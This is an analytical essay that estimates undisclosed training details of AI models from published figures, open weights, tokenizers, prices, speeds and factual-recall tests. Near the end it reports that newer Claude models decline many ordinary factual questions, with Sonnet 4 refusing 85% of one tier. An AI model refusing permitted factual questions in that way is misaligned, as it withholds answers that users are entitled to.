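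At the measured speed in the network table, 272.80 billion tokens a day, the cluster would need 54.2 days to process 14.8 trillion tokens. The published chip-hours, divided among 2,048 chips, also come to 54.2 days, which leaves no time for breakdowns. Yet Zhao and colleagues themselves list failed links and crashed servers among the hazards of long runs. DeepSeek's report says the run never had to return to an earlier checkpoint because of a training instability, but hardware can still fail in a stable run.

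DeepSeek probably calculated its total chip-hours rather than measuring them. The published 2.664 million is exactly its rate of 180,000 hours per trillion tokens multiplied by 14.8 trillion tokens. If the cluster lost a tenth of its time, the run took 2.96 million chip-hours and cost about $0.6 million more. It would still have finished in 60 days, which fits DeepSeek's statement that pretraining took "less than two months". The published hours are therefore best treated as a minimum.

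This also weakens the check. The measured speed and the published hours agree because one probably came from the other, and both came from DeepSeek. Their agreement rules out a careless exaggeration or an account that changed between December and May, but not a consistent falsehood. But each extra figure a developer publishes has to fit all the earlier ones, which makes a false claim harder to maintain. This benefit of the mosaic effect depends on developers publishing figures that overlap.

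### Recovering the batch size

Two rows of the network table look harmless: the cluster processed 272.80 billion tokens a day, and each step (one update of the parameters) took 19.926 seconds. Together they give the batch size, the number of tokens processed per update. Author's calculation, with 86,400 seconds in a day:

$$\frac{272.80 \times 10^{9}}{86{,}400} \times 19.926 \approx 62.91 \text{ million tokens per step}$$

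V3 trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens, so a step contained 15,360 sequences. Rounding in the two published numbers shifts the result by less than one sequence in either direction, and 15,360 is the only whole number that fits. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* confirms this figure, stating that DeepSeek raised the batch size from 3,072 to 15,360 sequences over the first 469 billion tokens and then kept it there.

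This result is far more precise than any estimate of compute or utilization, because it requires no assumption about efficiency. Coarser rounding wouldn't have hidden the batch size. If the table had listed 273 billion tokens and 20 seconds, the batch could have been anywhere from about 15,000 to 15,850 sequences. Developers usually pick multiples of a large power of two so that the work divides evenly among chips, and 15,360 is the only multiple of 512 in that range.

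We can also estimate the number of active parameters from the table. The lower count of 385 trillion operations per second leaves out half of the attention work, so that half is the 47 trillion difference between it and the higher count of 432 trillion. Subtracting another 47 trillion removes the other half, leaving 338 trillion operations per second for everything except attention. Each of the 2,048 chips processed about 1,542 tokens per second, which works out to 219 billion operations per token. Dividing by 6 gives 36.5 billion active parameters, compared with the published 37 billion.

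DeepSeek had already disclosed both numbers, so the table leaked nothing. For a developer that had kept them secret, the same table would have been a serious leak, and reviewers could easily have missed it because they would be unlikely to look for the batch size in a comparison of network cables.

The tokens per step don't determine the sequence length, since 7,680 sequences of 8,192 tokens would give the same total. The calculation also gives only the final batch size, not the gradual increase before it. Dividing 14.8 trillion tokens by 62.91 million gives about 235,000 steps, which is slightly too few because the early steps were smaller.

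### R1: an estimate that missed

DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, mostly with reinforcement learning. In each round, the model writes several answers to a question, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better-than-average answers more likely. DeepSeek first applied this to the V3 base model alone, producing R1-Zero, and then used what it had learned to train R1.

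The original R1 paper, published in January 2025, gave no figures for compute or cost. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek had left these figures out because they would have shown that the company owned more chips than its public image suggested. Epoch tried to calculate them. For the R1-Zero stage, it multiplied the number of steps by the questions per step, the answers per question and the tokens per answer to get the total tokens generated. It then allowed 8 operations per active parameter per token. Four of these are for generating the token, twice the usual number because V3's attention requires so much computation, and four are for the backward pass.

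Epoch read the number of steps and the average answer length (about 4,000 tokens) off the paper's charts. The paper didn't give the batch settings, so Epoch borrowed them from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the method. The result was 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or about $1 million if the chips ran as efficiently as in pretraining. Epoch warned that the batch settings were its largest source of uncertainty. It also put the cost of all the training between V3 and R1 at $1 million, and thought that figure as likely to be too low as too high.

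In September 2025, Nature published *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Its supplementary material put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, on top of the roughly $6 million for V3, Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported. DeepSeek's updated preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), breaks this down into 147,000 chip-hours, again priced at $2 each: 101,000 for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating fine-tuning data and 41,000 for R1. DeepSeek used 512 chips, a quarter of the V3 cluster, so the missing figures hadn't hidden a huge training run. The new figures don't show how many chips DeepSeek had in total, and they exclude early experiments with a smaller model on older A100 chips.

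TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* wrongly paired that cost with 80 hours on 512 chips, which would cost only about $82,000 at $2 per chip-hour. The 80 hours cover the R1 stage alone, and most of the money was spent on R1-Zero, which took 198 hours.

Epoch's total was 3.4 times too high. Its inputs for R1-Zero were much further off than that.

| R1-Zero | Epoch's estimate | DeepSeek's figure |
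|---|---|---|
| Steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Questions per step | 1,024 | 32 |
| Answers per question | 64 | 16 |
| Answers per step | 65,536 | 512 |
| Cost | about $1 million | $202,000 |

Epoch assumed 128 times too many answers per step, and about 98 times too many over the whole run, yet its cost estimate for R1-Zero was only five times too high. A second error must have cancelled most of the first. With Epoch's assumption of 4,000 tokens per answer, the true settings give 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Over 101,000 chip-hours, that is about 17 trillion operations per second per chip, or 2% of the 16-bit peak. Answers grew longer late in the run, so the true average may have been higher, but even 8,000 tokens would raise utilization only to 3 or 4%. Pretraining reached 35% by the same measure. Reinforcement learning therefore ran at about a tenth or a twentieth of pretraining's efficiency, below the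 one-fifth that Epoch had considered and dismissed as unrealistic.

The error in the batch size probably came from an ambiguous phrase. *DeepSeekMath* gives 64 outputs per question and a "training batch size" of 1,024, and Epoch took the 1,024 as questions. In the R1 paper, DeepSeek uses the same phrase for a batch of 512, made up of 32 questions with 16 answers each, so it counts answers. If it counted the same way in the earlier paper, the borrowed settings meant 1,024 answers per step, only twice R1-Zero's number. But correcting this mistake alone would have made Epoch's cost estimate worse. If Epoch had still assumed pretraining's efficiency, the estimate would have been about $16,000, or 13 times too low.

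Epoch also checked its $1 million estimate by applying DeepSeek's own V3 prices to the 2 trillion tokens it thought the model had generated. This gave $600,000 to $2.2 million, which roughly agrees with the estimate. But both calculations used the same token count, so the check could not have revealed the error in that count.

Long answers may account for much of the low utilization. DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time, enough for 16 steps, so R1-Zero needed 650 rounds, averaging 18 minutes each. At the 50 tokens per second that Epoch cites for R1 in normal service, an answer of the maximum permitted length would take 11 minutes. DeepSeek doubled the limit late in the run, which would raise this to 22 minutes. If a few answers in each round ran that long, most of the chips would have been nearly idle until those answers finished. Epoch checked whether waiting for text would slow the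 training, but it used the average answer length rather than the longest.

By March 2026, Epoch's researchers were assuming much lower efficiency for reinforcement learning. The main text of Denain and Wu's article gives a range of 5 to 20%, and its appendix gives 1 to 10%. Only the appendix's range would have included R1-Zero's efficiency.

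## gpt-oss: what one chip-hour figure and open weights reveal together

OpenAI published far fewer totals than DeepSeek when it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million H100-hours and the smaller one "almost 10x fewer". The card and its web edition both describe the training data only as "trillions of tokens".

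Anyone can download the gpt-oss weights and count the parameters, which gives another of the totals. For a closed model, outsiders have to estimate the size from clues such as price and speed. The larger gpt-oss model has 116.8 billion parameters, with 5.13 billion active, and the smaller has 20.9 billion, with 3.61 billion active. The active counts can also be calculated from the architecture. The larger model uses 4 of the 128 experts in each layer, so about 3.58 billion of its 114.71 billion expert parameters are active. Attention adds 0.96 billion and the output table 0.58 billion, for a total of 5.12 billion.

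That leaves tokens and utilization, and an outsider has to assume one to get the other.

### From chip-hours to tokens

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling, assumed 40% utilization. With the H100's 16-bit peak, the calculation goes:

- Chip time: 2.1 million hours × 3,600 = 7.56 × 10⁹ seconds
- Compute: 7.56 × 10⁹ × 989 trillion FLOP/s × 0.40 = 2.99 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- Tokens: 2.99 × 10²⁴ / (6 × 5.13 × 10⁹) = 97 trillion

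The 8-bit peak is twice as high, so it gives 194 trillion. Nesov's own results, 94 and 188 trillion, are about 3% lower, probably because of rounding.

Either number would be unusually high. Llama 4 Scout was trained on about 40 trillion tokens and Beam on 23.8 trillion. To reach 97 trillion, OpenAI would have had to go through a pool the size of Beam's seven times. That would also be 19,000 tokens per active parameter, compared with about 1,000 for Beam.

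Nesov guessed that the compute-optimal ratio for a model this sparse is 200 to 240 tokens per active parameter, which would make gpt-oss-120b 80 to 180 times overtrained. If so, a model trained at that ratio could have reached the same quality with a fifth to a tenth of the compute. Nesov thought OpenAI might accept the extra compute because it chose the model's size to make it cheap to run, and because training such a small model costs OpenAI little. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed, the run would have cost $4.2 million.

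So the motive is believable. The 40% is harder to defend.

### How fast the chips could have run

Forty percent of the 8-bit peak is 792 trillion operations per second. DeepSeek measured 385 trillion for V3 on comparable chips, and Meta reported 390 trillion for Behemoth. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which describes a widely used training library, reports 368 trillion per H100 for DeepSeek-V3 in 8-bit arithmetic, or 19% of the 8-bit peak. Runs like these reach about 40% of the *16-bit* peak, so an analyst who switches to the 8-bit peak should also roughly halve the assumed utilization. The unstated precision therefore matters much less than one would infer from the gap between 97 and 194 trillion.

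OpenAI post-trained the models with their expert weights in MXFP4, a 4-bit format, which suggests that pretraining used a more precise one. The H100 has no hardware acceleration for 4-bit arithmetic in any case.

An H100 can reach 40% of its 16-bit peak. The training runs in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering pretraining data, averaged 558 trillion operations per second, or 56% of the peak. It is less clear whether a very sparse mixture of experts can reach 40%. Beam reached only 21% in steady running and about 13% over the run's elapsed time. According to Reflection AI, the 21% figure leaves out attention, as 6ND does.

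NVIDIA's *GPT OSS 120B* documents a pretraining run of the gpt-oss-120b architecture on 64 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, at 1,966 tokens per second per chip. That is 58 trillion operations per second per chip, or 6% of peak. At that rate, 2.1 million chip-hours would cover only 15 trillion tokens. NVIDIA ran this to check that its software works, whereas OpenAI mentions expert-optimized kernels (low-level chip programs). OpenAI very likely achieved a higher rate, but nobody outside the company knows how much higher.

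The table applies each speed to all 2.1 million hours.

| Assumed speed | Trillion FLOP/s per H100 | Tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of 8-bit peak | 792 | 194T | 38,000 |
| 40% of 16-bit peak | 396 | 97T | 19,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 in Megatron Core | 368 | 90T | 18,000 |
| Llama 4 Maverick's average | 262 | 64T | 13,000 |
| 20% of 16-bit peak | 198 | 49T | 9,500 |
| Beam's 13% over elapsed time | 129 | 32T | 6,200 |
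| NVIDIA's software check | 58 | 15T | 2,900 |

One reader of Nesov's estimate suggested using 8ND instead of 6ND to account for recomputation, which would lower the estimate from 97 trillion tokens to 73 trillion. But MFU excludes recomputation, so the correction applies only if the 40% figure is meant to include all the computation the chip does.

A bigger uncertainty is whether the hours cover only pretraining. Nesov read them that way because OpenAI gives them under the heading "Pretraining", but the sentence itself refers to the hours the "training run" took "to complete". OpenAI then post-trained the models with reinforcement learning similar to that of its reasoning model o3, and gives no separate figure for that stage. For Beam, reinforcement learning took more than twice as much chip time as pretraining. If the 2.1 million hours were split the same way, the estimate of 97 trillion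 tokens would fall to 31 trillion, and the estimate at Beam's utilization would fall to 10 trillion.

I therefore estimate 10 to 100 trillion tokens, which narrows "trillions of tokens" less than Nesov's calculation first suggests. The conclusion about overtraining is much better supported. Even 10 trillion tokens would be 1,900 per active parameter, almost twice Beam's ratio, and 86 per total parameter, four times Chinchilla's.

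### A ratio that needs neither utilization nor precision

OpenAI's remark about the smaller model allows another calculation. If both runs had the same utilization and precision, those quantities cancel when one token count is divided by the other. Author's calculation, with H for chip-hours:

$$\frac{D_{120b}}{D_{20b}} = \frac{H_{120b}}{H_{20b}} \times \frac{N_{20b}}{N_{120b}} \approx 10 \times \frac{3.61}{5.13} \approx 7$$

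The difference in hours is "almost" tenfold according to the card, so 7 is the upper end. A ninefold difference would give 6.3. Attention hardly changes the result, because at a context of 4,096 tokens it adds about 6% to the operations of both models, which have attention heads of the same shape and alternate between full attention and a 128-token window.

So if the larger model was trained on 97 trillion tokens, the smaller was trained on about 14 trillion. This is odd because Meta used about the same number of tokens for the small and large models within Llama 2, and again within Llama 3.1. The case for overtraining is also normally strongest for the smallest model in a family, because training it on more tokens takes the least extra compute.

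The equal-utilization assumption may be wrong. For both models to have trained on the same number of tokens, the smaller run would have needed seven times the utilization of the larger, for example 40% against 5.7%, which would give 14 trillion tokens each. A twofold gap seems plausible to me, since the larger model's 128 experts per layer create more traffic between chips, but a sevenfold gap would mean OpenAI ran its main model about as slowly as NVIDIA's software check. In Llama 3.1, the 8B model had much lower utilization than the 405B. If gpt-oss followed that pattern, the ratio of tokens would be even larger than 7.

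The two models' hours may also cover different work. Extra post-training or repeated stages in the larger run would inflate its apparent token count. Alternatively, OpenAI may have trained the smaller model partly to imitate the larger one, which could require fewer tokens, though the card does not mention this.

A more ordinary explanation would be consistent with Nesov's reading. The larger model has 5.6 times as many total parameters, so a developer who kept tokens per *total* parameter constant would get a ratio not far below 7. The ratio is a reason to doubt the estimate, but I don't think it is enough to reject it. OpenAI could resolve this by publishing the smaller model's token count, because the larger model's could be approximately calculated from it.

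### Embedding norms and the strings a model has seen

The weights hold traces of what the training tokens were, which neither equation includes. In September 2025, Lennart Finke looked for these traces in gpt-oss's embedding table, which has one row of 2,880 numbers for each of the 201,088 tokens in the vocabulary. The norm of a row is its length as a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

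Training changes a token's row in two ways. When the token occurs in the data, the row gets an update that reduces the prediction error. A common technique called weight decay also shrinks the row slightly at every step, so the row of a token that never occurs only shrinks. Finke found about 936 tokens with norms near 2, while common English tokens such as "The" and " code" had norms above 230. The low group consisted almost entirely of reserved placeholders and a few unusual bytes, as one would expect of tokens that never occurred in training.

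In principle, those unused rows could even test the token estimate. If each step multiplies a row by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay, then a row that starts with norm n₀ has this norm after S steps:

$$n_S = n_0(1-\eta\lambda)^S$$

Anyone who knew n₀, η and λ could solve for the number of steps, S, and multiply it by the batch size to get the number of training tokens. OpenAI published none of these settings. Finke suggested reading the starting values from the spread of norms within the unused group, but decay shrinks the spread in the same proportion as the average, so the two measurements can't separate the starting size from the number of steps.

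Finke found that many of the non-English tokens with the highest norms were Chinese phrases from gambling and pornography sites, along with fragments of Abkhaz, Thai and other languages. If these tokens were merely rare, weight decay should have left them with low norms. Finke had no firm explanation, so high norms are better used to find odd tokens than to measure how often they occurred.

Finke then asked five models to translate about 50 of the Chinese tokens with the highest norms and to name the language of each. The models were the two gpt-oss models and three versions of GPT-5, OpenAI's closed flagship at the time, and each got four attempts per token. A language model receives each token as an ID number, without the characters it stands for, so to translate a rare token correctly it must have learned something about that ID in training. As a control, Finke put the same questions to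 Anthropic's Claude 4, which always answered correctly.

Of the 49 tokens in Finke's published table, the full GPT-5 got 18 right on all four attempts and 19 wrong on all four. The 18 include the name of a Chinese nationalist website and several phrases typical of adult sites. Getting a token right every time is good evidence that the string was in GPT-5's training data, but getting it wrong every time is weaker evidence that the string was absent, because a model may see a string a few times without learning what it means.

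The source of the strings is less certain. Finke noticed that the models did better on tokens with more search hits on GitHub, the code-hosting site, where people post both spam and lists of phrases for content filters to block. The rank correlation (Spearman's) was 0.448, on a scale where 1 means that the two orderings match exactly. As Finke acknowledged, a string with many hits on GitHub may just be common everywhere. A model can also learn a pornography site's phrases from a blocklist, without training on the site itself.

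Readers raised two further objections. The first was that many factors affect embedding norms, so nobody should draw conclusions from them without experiments that vary one factor at a time. I think this is right, and it's the main reason to put more weight on the translation test than on the norms. The second was that the decay argument assumes a particular form of weight decay and separate input and output tables. The tables are separate, because the card lists 1.16 billion parameters for the two together and a single table has 201,088 × 2,880, or 0.58 billion. The form of weight decay remains unknown.

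### From an open model to its closed siblings

Finke's test revealed information about GPT-5, whose weights are secret, because GPT-5 uses essentially the same vocabulary as gpt-oss. The open weights let Finke pick 50 promising tokens out of 200,000 before querying GPT-5. According to the model card, OpenAI also reused GPT-4o's pretraining filters for hazardous content and o3's style of reinforcement learning in gpt-oss.

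The open weights gave Finke a quicker way to choose the tokens, but most of the leaked information came from the shared vocabulary, which OpenAI had already published. Weeks earlier, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, had found the junk tokens without using any weights. They had experts label the Chinese tokens of more than two characters in the vocabulary that GPT-4o introduced, and 773 of them, or 46.6%, came from categories such as gambling, pornography and unofficial game servers. GPT-4o could explain only 43.7% of these, against 88.0% of normal Chinese tokens.

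Zhang, Wang and colleagues also estimated how common the junk was from token IDs, which a tokenizer assigns roughly in order of frequency. They fitted the relation between ID and frequency on public datasets, applied it to GPT-4o, and estimated that pages related to one Japanese adult-film actress made up about 0.5% of its Chinese training data. Nobody outside OpenAI can check that number, but the researchers added such pages to a public dataset to see whether the same tokens would appear.

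### Reading a data mixture from a tokenizer

The idea of inferring data proportions from a tokenizer comes from *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu et al., 2024). Most developers build their tokenizers with byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a body of text until the vocabulary is full. This produces an ordered list of merges. In GPT-4o's list, the 52nd merge joins a semicolon to a line break, a sign that the text contained a lot of code.

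Each merge also puts a limit on the mixture. Take an invented case with only English and Python. Suppose pair A occurs 30 times per million characters in English and 10 times in Python, and pair B occurs 12 and 40 times. If the tokenizer merged B first, B must have been more frequent overall. With α as the share of English:

$$12\alpha + 40(1-\alpha) \ge 30\alpha + 10(1-\alpha)$$

So α is at most 62.5%. Another merge might show that α is at least 50%, and thousands of merges can narrow the range to almost nothing. In general, for category shares αᵢ and the count c of each pair p in a sample of category i, every step t requires

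$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, c^{(t)}_{i,m^{(t)}} \ge \sum_i \alpha_i\, c^{(t)}_{i,p} \quad \text{for all } p \ne m^{(t)}$$

where m⁽ᵗ⁾ is the pair that the tokenizer merged. An outsider's samples never match the original text exactly, so some of these inequalities will fail. Hayase's team used linear programming to find the shares that violate them least.

The researchers tested the method on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures. The typical error was about 0.02 percentage points for mixtures of five languages, 0.06 for five programming languages, and 1.4 for five kinds of English text, such as books and web pages, which share most of their vocabulary. Accuracy also depends on good samples. When the researchers estimated pair counts from Wikipedia for tokenizers trained on web text, the typical error for ten languages rose from about 0.01 points to 1.7.

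The method estimated that 39% of the text used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer was non-English, compared with 3.2% for GPT-3.5's. OpenAI built the gpt-oss tokenizer by adding chat-format tokens to GPT-4o's, so the estimate also applies to the text behind the gpt-oss tokenizer. That text can differ greatly from the model's pretraining data. Meta reported that books made up 4.5% of the data for its first Llama model, but Hayase and colleagues inferred 23.1% from its tokenizer and suspected that Meta had trained the tokenizer on a different mixture. The gap could well be larger for gpt-oss, because OpenAI reused a tokenizer from 2024 for a text-only model focused on science, mathematics and code.

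Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) later made finer estimates in *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*, using token IDs to estimate the frequency of individual tokens. The average error was as low as 3%, but it reached 24% when they fitted the method to a single, poorly matched kind of text. They too note that the tokenizer's corpus may differ from the pretraining corpus, and their method doesn't resolve this.

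*LLMSurgeon* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's training mixture without using the tokenizer. The method has the model generate text from neutral prompts and uses a classifier to sort the text by domain. It then solves for the mixture that would have produced the classifier's answers, given how often the classifier confuses one domain with another. With six broad domains, the estimated mixture overlapped with the documented one by 79 to 95%. The overlap fell to 62–66% with 17 domains and 30% with 87 programming languages. The method assumes that a model writes about each domain in the same style as its training data, and training a model to reason and chat makes that less true. OpenAI released gpt-oss only after such training, so I expect the method to do worse on it.

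### Approximating training data from weights

In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to find usable training examples, not just proportions. They assumed that an outsider has the weights from before and after fine-tuning (a short, later round of training on a particular task) and knows the optimizer and the number of steps.

Subtracting the earlier weights from the later ones gives the direction in which fine-tuning moved the model. The method then searches a large public collection for texts that would have pushed the model the same way:

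1. The fine-tuned model labels each candidate text.
2. For each text, the researchers calculate the gradient, which gives the change in the weights that training on that text would cause. To save computation they use only the last layer, and they repeat the calculation at points between the two sets of weights.
3. They add texts one at a time, choosing the one that best aligns the combined change with the true direction.

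The last step is to train a fresh copy of the original model on the selected texts. On a task of sorting news stories into four topics, 1,000 texts selected from Wikipedia gave 80% accuracy, compared with 66% for random texts and 88% for the real data. On a harder task with 14 categories, the selected texts gave only 60%, compared with 40% for random texts and 88% for the real data. For a Llama model fine-tuned on web documents, the method lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 3.3 to 2.3, compared with 2.0 for the real data.

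These results show more about how useful the selected texts are than about how well they recover the real data. In the Llama test, the selected texts were hardly any closer to the real data in vocabulary or meaning than random texts were. That may not matter to someone who wants to copy a model's abilities, but an auditor checking whether a developer used a certain book would learn very little.

*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used the same two sets of weights to estimate the mixture of the fine-tuning data. The average error in each category's share was 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, both small, old models. Guessing equal shares would have given an error of 15.4 points, so the gain for GPT-2 was modest.

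Neither method can recover gpt-oss's own training data, because OpenAI released only the finished models, so there are no earlier weights to subtract from them. But if a company fine-tunes gpt-oss on private documents and publishes the new weights, outsiders have the weights from both before and after fine-tuning.

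## Closed models: estimating size from price, speed and factual recall

Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an API, usually without stating a parameter count, so outsiders can't use 6ND or calculate tokens per parameter. But customers can see the price, how fast the model generates text and how well it recalls facts, all of which depend partly on size.

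### Price and speed

*Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, December 2024) estimates GPT-4o's size from its price and speed. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second for $10 per million output tokens, while its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, ran at no more than about 55 tokens per second and cost $30. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, modelled the cost of serving scaled-down versions of the original GPT-4 on Nvidia H200 chips at $3 an hour, and concluded that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size. If GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, a figure OpenAI hasn't confirmed, GPT-4o had roughly 200 billion. Erdil estimated that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was slower and more expensive, had around 400 billion, and warned that the GPT-4o estimate could easily be off by a factor of 2.

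Speed depends on size because the chips must read from memory every parameter that the model uses for a token. That puts a ceiling on the number of parameters:

$$N \le \frac{W}{v \times b}$$

W is the combined memory bandwidth of the chips that hold one copy of the model, in bytes per second, v is the number of tokens one user receives per second, and b is the number of bytes per parameter.

Take Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 4.5 (Non-reasoning) Benchmarks y análisis de proveedores de API* lists a speed of 48.1 tokens per second on Anthropic's own service. Suppose that Anthropic ran it on servers of eight H200s, each of which can read 4.8 trillion bytes per second:

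- Combined bandwidth: 8 × 4.8 trillion = 38.4 trillion bytes per second
- Bytes read per token: 38.4 trillion / 48.1 = 798 billion
- Parameters, at one byte each: at most about 800 billion

Anthropic also uses Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Amazon links 64 of them into one machine with a combined bandwidth of 185 trillion bytes per second, which raises the ceiling almost fivefold. The ceiling also depends on the number format.

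| Number format | Ceiling with 8 H200s | Ceiling with 64 Trainium2 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0.4T | 1.9T |
| 8-bit | 0.8T | 3.8T |
| 4-bit | 1.6T | 7.7T |

The highest ceiling is 19 times the lowest, and the true size could be well below any of them. Chips never reach their full bandwidth, and they use some of it to read the stored context of each conversation. If only half of the full bandwidth goes to reading the weights, every ceiling halves. Speculative decoding raises the ceilings. A small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass, so the large model can produce two or three tokens each time the chips read its weights.

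The formula's ceiling applies to active parameters when a server handles a single user, and to something close to total parameters when the server is busy. A server reads the weights once for a whole batch of users, but in a mixture of experts each user's token needs different experts. With Beam's layout of 256 experts per layer and 8 per token, a batch of 64 tokens would use about 87% of the experts if the choices were random.

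Comparing two models' speeds avoids some of these unknowns but magnifies the rest. In a model of serving costs that Epoch AI released in 2025, a dense model's speed falls roughly with the square root of its size. Estimating relative size therefore means squaring the ratio of the two speeds, which also squares any error in that ratio. Speeds can differ a lot between providers even when they serve the same model. Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that choosing among providers raised the average speed of DeepSeek-V3.2 by about 90% over DeepSeek's own service. An analyst who applied the square-root rule to those two speeds would conclude that the faster service ran a model about 3.6 times smaller.

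Price is harder still to interpret because it includes an unknown margin. Opus 4.5 launched at $25 per million output tokens (Willison, 2025, *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*). At Erdil's $3 per chip-hour, the server of eight H200s would cost $24 an hour. If we ignore the cost of processing prompts, it would break even with only six users at a time. With 64 users at the same speed, a million tokens would cost about $2.20, and the rest of the price would be margin. Customers can't see how many people share a server, so they can't tell a large model with a low margin from a small one with a high margin. Li, He and their co-workers found no simple relation between listed price and either total or active parameters, even for open-weight models, whose sizes are public.

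In 2024, researchers measured closed models more directly by recovering a hidden dimension (the width of a model's internal representation) through an API, and providers responded by restricting the features involved, according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The paper's newer method, which relies partly on response times, estimates parameter counts with an average error of about 53% on open models above 3 billion parameters.

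### Factual recall

A model's factual recall doesn't depend on the hardware that serves it. Nobody can deduce the founding year of an obscure museum, so a model that answers correctly has almost certainly stored it. Experiments suggest that models can store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a model that recalls more obscure facts probably has more parameters.

Bojie Li, chief scientist of the startup Pine AI, turned this into a test in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (April 2026) and later revised it. The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. Many ask for a founding year. Others ask for a computer scientist's field and one piece of evidence, such as a paper or a co-author. Li assigned the tiers using six models of increasing size. A question belongs in tier 4, for example, if the fourth model can answer it and the third can't. None of the six can answer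 the questions in tier 7.

A model's accuracy, A, is the average of its scores in the seven tiers. Li fitted a straight line to the accuracy of 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and inverted it to estimate the size of closed ones:

$$A = \alpha \log_{10} N + \beta, \qquad \hat{N} = 10^{(A-\beta)/\alpha}$$

With α at 0.159, a tenfold increase in size adds 15.9 percentage points to accuracy. Size accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.910). When Li left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, the median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of predictions were within a factor of 2. The 90% interval extends a factor of 3.2 either way.

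Ordinary benchmarks work less well for estimating size because models of a given size keep improving at them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, scores at a fixed size rose by about 2 points a month. On Li's questions they rose by about 0.1, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so a newer model shouldn't look larger merely because it's newer.

| Closed model | Accuracy | 90% range for total parameters |
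|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 1.5T to 15.1T |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 1.1T to 11.2T |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 0.9T to 9.6T |
| Grok-4 | 76.6% | 0.6T to 6.3T |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 76.5% | 0.6T to 6.3T |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.1% | 0.3T to 2.9T |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68.2% | 0.2T to 1.9T |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 0.07T to 0.75T |

These ranges are too wide to settle some basic questions. In 2024 Erdil gave about 80% odds that most next-generation models would be larger than GPT-4. The estimates for GPT-5 range from a third of GPT-4's supposed size to three and a half times that size, so they don't show whether it is larger.

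Li's estimates can still be a useful check on sizes inferred from price. The central estimates for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.1 are almost the same, 892 billion and 847 billion parameters, even though Opus 4.5 cost a third as much per token. The lower price is more likely to reflect cheaper serving or a thinner margin, although the errors in the estimates are too large to rule out a smaller model.

### Refusals and scoring rules

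Opus 4.8 probably isn't the smallest model in the table. Li gives no credit when a model declines to answer, so a model that knows a fact but declines to state it scores the same as one that doesn't know it. Later versions of Opus decline much more often.

Refusals can greatly reduce a size estimate, because losing 8 points of accuracy cuts it by a factor of 3.2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and refused 15% of the tier 5 questions. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1% and refused 85% of them. On Li's line, that 21.5-point drop makes Sonnet 4 look 22 times smaller. Li therefore treats the estimates for models that refuse often as lower bounds.

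The stated errors don't fully allow for this. Li excluded models that refused extremely often or were damaged by later training from the 93 used for calibration, but didn't filter the closed models in the same way. The 3.2× interval is therefore probably too narrow for a closed model that often declines to answer, mainly at the upper end.

The estimates also depend on how Li scores wrong answers. The first version of the paper deducted points for them and put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturgeon and Chan (2026), in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, reran the analysis and found that Li's code raised negative tier scores to zero, although the paper said it didn't. This mostly helped small models, which guess more often, and so flattened the line. On a flatter line, each extra point of accuracy implies a larger increase in parameters. Ten extra points multiplied the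 estimated size by 4.8 with the floor at zero and by 2.3 without it. Sturgeon and Chan also removed 131 questions that were ambiguous or had incorrect reference answers. Together, the two corrections reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 to 1.5 trillion, with a range of 0.3 to 8.3 trillion. They offered this figure as evidence of how much the method's choices matter, not as a better estimate.

In reply, Li listed the results of different scoring rules and calibration sets, which put GPT-5.5 anywhere from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, and conceded that the method couldn't yet estimate closed models reliably. The revised version doesn't deduct points for wrong answers and gives 4.7 trillion. Results on the open models can't establish that this simpler rule is right for closed models, because changing the deduction moves R² by at most 0.03 but changes the closed-model estimates two- or threefold,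 depending on the developer. The 3.2× interval doesn't include the uncertainty about which rule to use.

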